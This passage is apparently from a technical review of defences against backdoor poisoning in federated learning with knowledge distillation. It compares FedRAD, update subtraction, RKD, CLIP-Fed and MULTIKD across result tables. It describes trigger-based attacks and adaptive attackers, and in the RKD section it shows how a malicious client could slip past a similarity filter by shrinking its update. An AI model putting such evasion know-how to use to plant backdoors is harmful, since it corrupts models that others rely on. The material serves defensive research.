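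Inspecting the data would catch a crude attack. In the CIFAR-10 test, about 18 of every 100 generated pictures had a trigger and usually an obviously wrong label. Even if the attacker poisoned only 5% of each non-target class, a random sample of 100 pictures would contain no poisoned pictures only about 1% of the time. With Ma and colleagues' attack at its lowest rate, a sample of the same size would contain none 37% of the time. If the pictures had no labels, the only visible sign would be a 3×3-pixel patch.

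Ma and colleagues propose automatic filters but did not test them. One rejects pictures whose predicted class changes when the server slightly shifts or distorts them. This may work against simple pixel changes, but some manipulation methods are designed to survive such distortions, including EOTPGD, which succeeded 100% of the time in their experiments. Another filter looks for groups of similar pictures that the teacher assigns to an unrelated class.

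Clean data that the operator has collected independently offer stronger protection. In Hong and colleagues' tests, distilling backdoored teachers on 10,000 clean images kept attack success below 18% for all ten triggers. An operator with too little clean data for both initialisation and distillation should probably save it for distillation. A backdoor from poisoned initialisation faded when the distillation data were clean, but poisoned distillation data eventually corrupted models that had started clean. This recommendation rests on a single ablation with CIFAR-10.

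The operator can also use a small clean set to check a larger suspect one, by training a classifier on the clean set and inspecting the generated examples whose labels differ from its predictions. These should include mislabelled pictures with a trigger, though they will be hard to find if the classifier makes many mistakes of its own.

Many operators have no such data, but the clients have real examples and could run the same check. In FedMD, clients already receive the public dataset, so they can inspect it before training on it. In FedDF, only the server sees the transfer set, so it would have to share it with the clients first.

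## Removing or blocking client backdoors at the server

In a hybrid scheme, clients can put a backdoor directly into the student's initial parameters, even if the transfer set is clean. Several defences use distillation against such backdoors. Most combine it with a method for deciding which clients to trust, and it is often unclear which of the two stops the attack.

### FedRAD

FedRAD, from 2021, weights each client's parameters by how often its logits are the median, then distils towards the median logits. With 10,000 transfer images and ten classes, there are 100,000 medians, so 30 clients equally likely to supply the median would each supply about 3,333. The server also adjusts the weights for each client's dataset size.

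Sturluson and colleagues tested FedRAD on MNIST digits with 30 clients. The table compares its error rates (%) with those of a simpler rule that takes the median of each parameter.

| Attack | Parameter median, IID | Parameter median, α = 0.1 | FedRAD, IID | FedRAD, α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.3 | 81.2 | 5.3 | 9.4 |
| Ten noisy clients | 5.4 | 69.2 | 5.4 | 12.6 |
| Ten mislabelling clients | 25.1 | 90.1 | 5.9 | 13.1 |
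| Five of each | 8.0 | 89.1 | 5.6 | 11.0 |

On strongly non-IID data, taking the median of the clients' parameters failed even when every client was honest. Comparing their outputs, as FedRAD does, worked much better, but the results depended on the transfer set. When the transfer set was random noise instead of digits, FedRAD's error rate was 5.3% with noisy clients on IID data but 90.2% with mislabelling clients. With ten noisy and ten mislabelling clients, which left the honest clients in a minority, its error rate was about 60% even with real digits.

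None of these attacks planted a backdoor. Fang and Chen's F3BA later did, and FedRAD did not stop it.

### Subtracting an attacker's updates

Federated unlearning starts after the operator has identified an attacker by other means. Wu, Zhu and colleagues, in *Unlearning Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning*, have the server keep a running total of each client's updates. If client $i$ is the attacker, $\Delta_{t,i}$ is its update in round $t$, and the server averages $N$ clients over $K$ rounds, the corrected model is

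$$w'_K = w_K - \frac{1}{N} \sum_{t=1}^{K} \Delta_{t,i}$$

This damages the model, because the honest clients' later updates were built on the updates the server removed. The server repairs the model by distillation on unlabelled data without triggers, using the old, backdoored model as the teacher and the damaged one as the student.

Ten clients with IID data, one of them malicious, took part in every round. The server's unlabelled dataset came from the same source as the clients' data and was the same size as one client's dataset. Each entry gives clean accuracy and attack success rate in per cent. "Retrained" means federated training from scratch without the attacker, and "random student" means distilling the backdoored model into a model that starts with random weights.

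| Task and model | Before | Retrained | Subtracted | Subtracted and distilled | Random student |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small network | 98.9 / 98.9 | 98.7 / 0.3 | 93.6 / 0.1 | 98.7 / 0.3 | 98.7 / 0.5 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 78.3 / 94.7 | 77.8 / 4.3 | 26.6 / 0.0 | 79.1 / 3.9 | 72.8 / 7.2 |
| CIFAR-10, MobileNet | 78.8 / 86.9 | 77.8 / 4.9 | 37.3 / 0.0 | 79.4 / 4.4 | 68.4 / 14.7 |
| Traffic signs, AlexNet | 99.7 / 96.0 | 99.6 / 0.0 | 11.2 / 0.0 | 99.2 / 0.0 | 98.3 / 7.5 |
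| Film reviews, DistilBERT | 92.4 / 100 | 92.4 / 8.9 | 91.6 / 5.6 | 92.9 / 7.5 | 88.1 / 12.3 |

Distillation restored accuracy but not the backdoor, even though the teacher still had it. This supports the filter argument for simple artificial triggers. The results from the random students support it less clearly. These students were also less accurate on CIFAR-10, so some of their apparent backdoor behavior there may be ordinary error, but that hardly explains the 7.5% on traffic signs.

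Subtraction seems to matter more than the method of repair. When the honest clients kept training the backdoored model without subtraction, the attack still succeeded 76% to 100% of the time. Training after subtraction reduced that to at most 7.6%, about the same as with distillation. Distillation's advantage is that it needs no help from the clients.

Wu and colleagues claim that subtraction guarantees complete removal, but they assume that honest clients' updates carry no trace of the backdoor. Honest clients start each round from a backdoored model, so their updates depend on the backdoor too. The backdoor's very low success rates after subtraction are also weak evidence of removal when the model had stopped working.

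A backdoor can survive if the server fails to identify all the attackers. In a test on MNIST, four attackers each trained on a different piece of one trigger. The full trigger still worked after the server subtracted one attacker's updates and distilled, and the server had to remove at least two attackers to stop it. When the four attackers used separate triggers with separate target classes, subtracting one attacker's updates left the other three backdoors intact, but distillation then suppressed them. So clean distillation can sometimes remove a backdoor already in the student.

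On MNIST, the repaired model stayed free of the backdoor as long as fewer than 10% of the inputs in the transfer set had the trigger. Wu and colleagues argue that natural triggers are far rarer than this, since only 21 of 6,000 CIFAR-10 cars have the racing stripes that Bagdasaryan and colleagues used. But an attacker can choose a common feature as the trigger. Lee and colleagues' corner trigger survived distillation when about 5% of the images matched it, so 10% is not a safe limit in general.

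### Choosing teachers before distilling

Later defences try to exclude malicious clients during training instead of waiting for someone to identify them. Alharbi, Marcolino and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Knowledge Distillation in Federated Learning*, proposed RKD, which filters clients in two stages before it distils:

1. The server computes the cosine similarity between each client's parameters and those of the current shared model. This is the cosine of the angle between them, so 1 means the same direction.
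2. A clustering algorithm, HDBSCAN, groups clients with similar scores. The server trusts the group with the highest average score.
3. Within this group, the server takes the median of each parameter and drops the models that lie unusually far from it.
4. It averages the remaining models and distils their averaged logits into the result, using unlabelled data. It also averages the student's weights over the course of distillation, which makes training steadier.

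The server does not send the new shared model to excluded clients. In a variant, it sends them a copy with a little noise added, so that they cannot tell they have been flagged.

The tests used 30 clients, of which 20%, 40% or 60% were malicious and put a trigger into half of their training data. The unlabelled distillation data made up 16% of all the training data. Two of the five attacks, ADBA and TSBA, are new. ADBA optimises its trigger to survive distillation, and TSBA scales its update to stay within the normal range.

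| Attack | Non-IID tests |
|---|---|
| A3FL (optimised trigger) | CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, α = 0.3 |
| F3BA (flips selected weights) | CIFAR-10 and EMNIST, α = 0.5; Fashion-MNIST, α = 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1 |
| DBA (split trigger) | CIFAR-10 and EMNIST, α = 0.9 |
| ADBA | CIFAR-10, α = 0.5 |
| TSBA | CIFAR-10 and EMNIST, α = 0.5 |

Alharbi and colleagues report that RKD kept accuracy above 80% and attack success below 17%, including against F3BA, which had beaten FedDF and FedRAD. The attacks are hard to rank because they were tested at different degrees of non-IID data, with DBA tested only at the mildest. They tested only F3BA at several non-IID settings, with 60% of the clients malicious. RKD kept F3BA's success rate low in all of them, though every method lost accuracy as the clients' data became more dissimilar. At α = 0.1, some of the competing methods also had low attack success, but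 only because their models had collapsed.

The ablation shows that RKD relies on filtering to stop the attack and on distillation to keep the model accurate enough to use. Without the two filtering stages, RKD held up reasonably well against DBA from 20% of the clients, but its protection dropped sharply at 40%, and it failed against F3BA from 60%. Filtering without distillation blocked the backdoor but lowered accuracy by about 20 points.

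The filter has a weakness that these tests did not cover. RKD can cope with a malicious majority because it keeps the group most similar to the shared model, not the largest group. But a client can raise its similarity by changing the model less. Suppose the shared model has two parameters, 10 and 0. An honest client returns (10, 1), with a similarity of 0.995, and a malicious one returns (10, 3), with 0.958. If the malicious client shrinks its change to a quarter of its size and returns (10, 0.75), its similarity rises to 0.997. If the two kinds of client form separate groups, the server now keeps the attackers and excludes the honest clients, so the attackers can build up the backdoor in small steps.

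The filter is also sensitive to its settings. HDBSCAN needs a minimum group size, which RKD sets to $\max(2, \lceil 0.2N - r \rceil)$ for $N$ clients in round $r$, counting from zero. With 30 clients, the minimum is 6, 5, 4 and 3 in the first four rounds and 2 after that. A fixed minimum of 2 led to a high attack success rate, so the larger minimums in the first four rounds must have made the difference. The exclusion rule may explain why these rounds matter. An excluded client keeps training its old model, which probably drifts further from the shared one and keeps the client excluded. An honest client that the server excludes by mistake early on could also stay excluded.

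### A teacher from outside the federation

In *A Vision-Language Pre-training Model-Guided Approach for Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025), Gai, Wang and colleagues propose CLIP-Fed, which uses CLIP as the teacher instead of the clients' models. CLIP is a public model trained to match images with descriptions. The server still clusters the clients' parameters and averages the largest cluster, which must include at least half of the clients. It then trains the averaged model on generated images with two losses. One pulls the features for each image towards CLIP's features for the same class and away from those of other classes. The other is an ordinary distillation loss based on CLIP's predictions.

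The server also puts a visible patch on some images, finds the frequency band that the patch changes most, and adds noise in that band to the generated images while keeping their correct labels. This trains the student to ignore patterns that resemble a patch.

The entries are again clean accuracy and attack success rate in per cent. FLAME is an older defence that clusters client models, clips their updates and adds noise, but does not distil.

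| Dataset and trigger | Averaging | FLAME | CLIP-Fed without distillation | CLIP-Fed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, patch | 78.9 / 96.1 | 70.8 / 3.6 | 75.1 / 7.4 | 81.5 / 2.8 |
| CIFAR-10, split patch | 78.2 / 91.7 | 72.8 / 4.2 | 75.7 / 4.0 | 81.8 / 1.9 |
| CIFAR-100, patch | 43.1 / 97.1 | 45.1 / 38.0 | 44.8 / 0.5 | 45.5 / 0.4 |
| CIFAR-100, split patch | 46.0 / 93.7 | 45.2 / 0.6 | 45.4 / 0.5 | 46.2 / 0.4 |

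On CIFAR-10, distillation again improved accuracy more than security. Part of the accuracy gain probably comes from access to CLIP, which FLAME did not have. On CIFAR-100 with a patch trigger, the backdoor still worked 38% of the time under FLAME, while CLIP-Fed almost entirely removed it. Gai and colleagues did not test their filter with both training losses removed, so the source of this improvement is uncertain.

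With an outside teacher, malicious clients cannot influence the distillation targets. But the operator has to trust CLIP and the image generator, and CLIP must already work well on the task. Assuming that it does is fair for photographs of animals and vehicles, but less so for a hospital's specialised scans.

### Matching the inside of the teachers

*MULTIKD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, AAAI 2026) uses no filter. Its models classify graphs, such as molecules with atoms as nodes and bonds as links, and a typical trigger is a small group of nodes that the attacker adds. The server averages the uploaded models to create the student and uses all of them, including any malicious ones, as teachers.

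The student learns to match the teachers' attention maps on clean graphs, which show which nodes each layer responds to most. To compute a layer's map, the server sums the squared activations for each node, then standardises these sums by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. For example, sums of 25, 4 and 1 for three atoms become 1.4, −0.6 and −0.8. A malicious client gains nothing by scaling up all its activations, because multiplying them by the same number leaves the map unchanged.

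The server also computes the cosine similarity between the maps of each pair of layers. The student has to match the teachers' maps and these relations as well as the true labels:

$$L = L_{\text{labels}} + \alpha\, L_{\text{attention}} + \beta\, L_{\text{relations}}, \qquad \alpha = \beta = 0.5$$

Here α is a weight, not the measure of non-IID data. This defence is more demanding than RKD because the server's clean data must be correctly labelled. In the experiments, the server used 5% of the test set. This could raise a 70% accuracy score by up to 1.5 percentage points, unless Zhang and colleagues excluded those graphs when measuring accuracy.

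The abstract reports attack success of at most 8% and an accuracy loss of at most 5%. The next table gives attack success rates, in per cent, across four IID datasets and a separate non-IID test. Accuracy changes are in percentage points, relative to the attacked model without a defence.

| Attack | IID, no defence | IID, MULTIKD | Non-IID, no defence | Non-IID, MULTIKD | Non-IID, accuracy change |
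|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subgraph (fixed trigger) | 24.1–31.7 | 0.5–8.6 | 37.4 | 9.7 | −0.5 |
| UGBA (adaptive trigger) | 73.9–98.9 | 0.1–8.0 | 66.5 | 1.0 | −6.3 |
| Motif (frequency-based trigger) | 38.5–78.1 | 1.3–7.8 | 47.2 | 8.6 | −3.7 |
| Opt-GDBA (one optimised trigger per attacker) | 44.6–82.3 | 0.1–6.8 | 70.9 | 0.5 | −4.9 |

Three of the 20 success rates exceed 8%, one of them on IID data. Accuracy loss stays within the limit on IID data, where the largest loss was 3.7 points, but exceeds it in one non-IID case. These overshoots are small. A bigger problem is that Zhang and colleagues do not state how many of the ten clients were malicious. The server drew five clients per round, so one attacker among them would be a fifth of the teachers.

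Some of the success rates are also hard to interpret. NCI1, one of the datasets, has only two classes. Under the Subgraph attack, the undefended model's accuracy on it was 61.9%, so ordinary mistakes alone could explain the 31.7% attack success rate, and the model may never have learned the backdoor. Under Opt-GDBA, the success rate seems too low. The defended model misclassified about three in ten graphs but put only 0.1% of triggered graphs in the attacker's class. Unless it almost never put ordinary graphs in that class by mistake, it must have treated triggered graphs differently from ordinary ones.

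In an ablation on three datasets, attack success was 26% to 43% when matching only the attention maps, 14% to 18% when matching only the relations, and at most 6.8% when matching both. All three versions also trained on the labels. Zhang and colleagues did not test training on the labels alone, so it is unclear how much the teachers add to plain fine-tuning on clean data.

### Attackers who know the defence

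All these experiments used attacks that other researchers had designed before the defence existed. *Hammer and Anvil* (Fenaux, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests an attacker who adapts to the defence. This attacker knows the server's rule, its settings and every honest update before sending its own. A real client would know less, so the results show the worst case.

Defences differ in how far a malicious update must lie from the honest average for them to work. Filters and robust averages catch updates that are far away, while removal methods, such as fine-tuning the shared model on clean data, erase backdoors from updates that are close. If a filter catches everything beyond a distance of 5 and fine-tuning erases everything within 3, an update at a distance of 4 gets past both. Combining the two is safe only if their ranges overlap.

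Fenaux and colleagues used a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with 20 clients, of which at most eight were malicious. They considered a defence successful if the attack success rate was below 50%. For fine-tuning, the server had 2,000 labelled clean images, about as many as one client held, and clipped its gradients to keep training stable. The table shows the smallest number of malicious clients that broke each defence, with the attack success rate (%) in brackets.

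| Filter or averaging rule | Alone | With clean fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 (99.6) | 1 (87.5) |
| Limit on update length | 1 (90.5) | 4 (67.9) |
| Krum | 1 (97.3) | Not broken by 8 (26.9) |
| FLAME | 2 (55.6) | Not broken by 8 (13.7) |
| Median of group averages | 2 (99.8) | 2 (84.7) |
| Multi-Metrics (combines three distances) | 4 (98.9) | Not broken by 8 (35.5) |

The combinations were much stronger, which is encouraging for RKD and CLIP-Fed because both apply a filter and then train further. MULTIKD has no filter, so a malicious client could embed the backdoor more deeply in the student by scaling up its update, as in model replacement. That approach beat clean fine-tuning when one client in 20 was malicious. However, Fenaux and colleagues didn't test any defence that uses distillation, so these are predictions.

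Their figures also indicate how much standard attacks understate the danger. With eight malicious clients, four older attacks succeeded 3.1% to 3.8% of the time against Multi-Metrics with fine-tuning, while the adaptive attack succeeded 35.5% of the time. A backdoor that works on a third of attempts is a serious problem even if the defence counts as "not broken". The low success rates reported for RKD, CLIP-Fed and MULTIKD come from tests against the older kind of attack.

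Even the adaptive attacker was not the strongest possible, because it optimised its updates to get past the filter but not to survive the fine-tuning. Clean training can leave even a small change in place if the change doesn't affect clean outputs, so an attacker who chose such a direction, as F3BA roughly does, might get past both defences. Fenaux and colleagues argue that optimising against the fine-tuning as well would make no difference, because the largest update that passes the filter is also the hardest to remove. That would be true if the difficulty of removing an update depended only on its size.

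### Where each defence can be used

Secure aggregation hides individual updates, so it rules out FedRAD, RKD, MULTIKD and the clustering step of CLIP-Fed. It also rules out subtraction, which needs each client's own total. Removal methods can still be used because they need only the combined model, but clean fine-tuning alone failed against a single adaptive client. Cryptographic proofs can enforce a limit on update length without revealing the updates. Combined with fine-tuning, this limit held when fewer than four of 20 clients were malicious.

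Prediction-only schemes also rule out most of these defences, in this case because the server never receives parameters or internal features. FedRAD's median logits would still work as distillation targets, and the training steps of CLIP-Fed and clean fine-tuning would still work because they act on the server's own model. Rules for combining predictions, such as ExpGuard and Cronus, suit these schemes best, but their tests covered attacks on accuracy, not backdoors.

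The filters in RKD and CLIP-Fed compare parameters directly, so all clients must use the same architecture, even in hybrid schemes. A server could filter separately within each architecture, but an attacker would then need to control only a majority of one small group. The experiments also used small models. The largest language model was DistilBERT, and it only classified reviews.

The last table compares these defences, along with the activation limits and single-model cleansing from earlier sections, at each of the four points of entry. "Untested" means the defence might work at that point, but its experiments did not cover the case.

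| Defence | Client parameters | Client predictions | Transfer set | Server's pretrained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedRAD | Stops noise and wrong labels, but not F3BA | Stops wrong labels | Must be clean | No protection |
| Subtraction and distillation | Yes, once the attacker is known | No protection | Tolerated under 10% triggered inputs on MNIST | No protection |
| RKD | Yes, against standard attacks | Yes, by excluding the client | Must be clean | No protection |
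| CLIP-Fed | Yes, against standard attacks | Not used | Must be clean | Untested |
| MULTIKD | Yes, against standard attacks on graphs | Not used | Must be clean and labelled | Untested |
| Filter and clean fine-tuning | Yes, against some adaptive attacks | Untested | Must be clean and labelled | Untested |
| ExpGuard, Cronus | No protection | Limit accuracy loss; backdoors untested | No protection | No protection |
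| Activation limits | Partly | Untested | Yes, against a fixed patch | Only where poisoned data trained it |
| Cleansing by distillation | Untested | Untested | Must be clean | Yes, against most artificial triggers |
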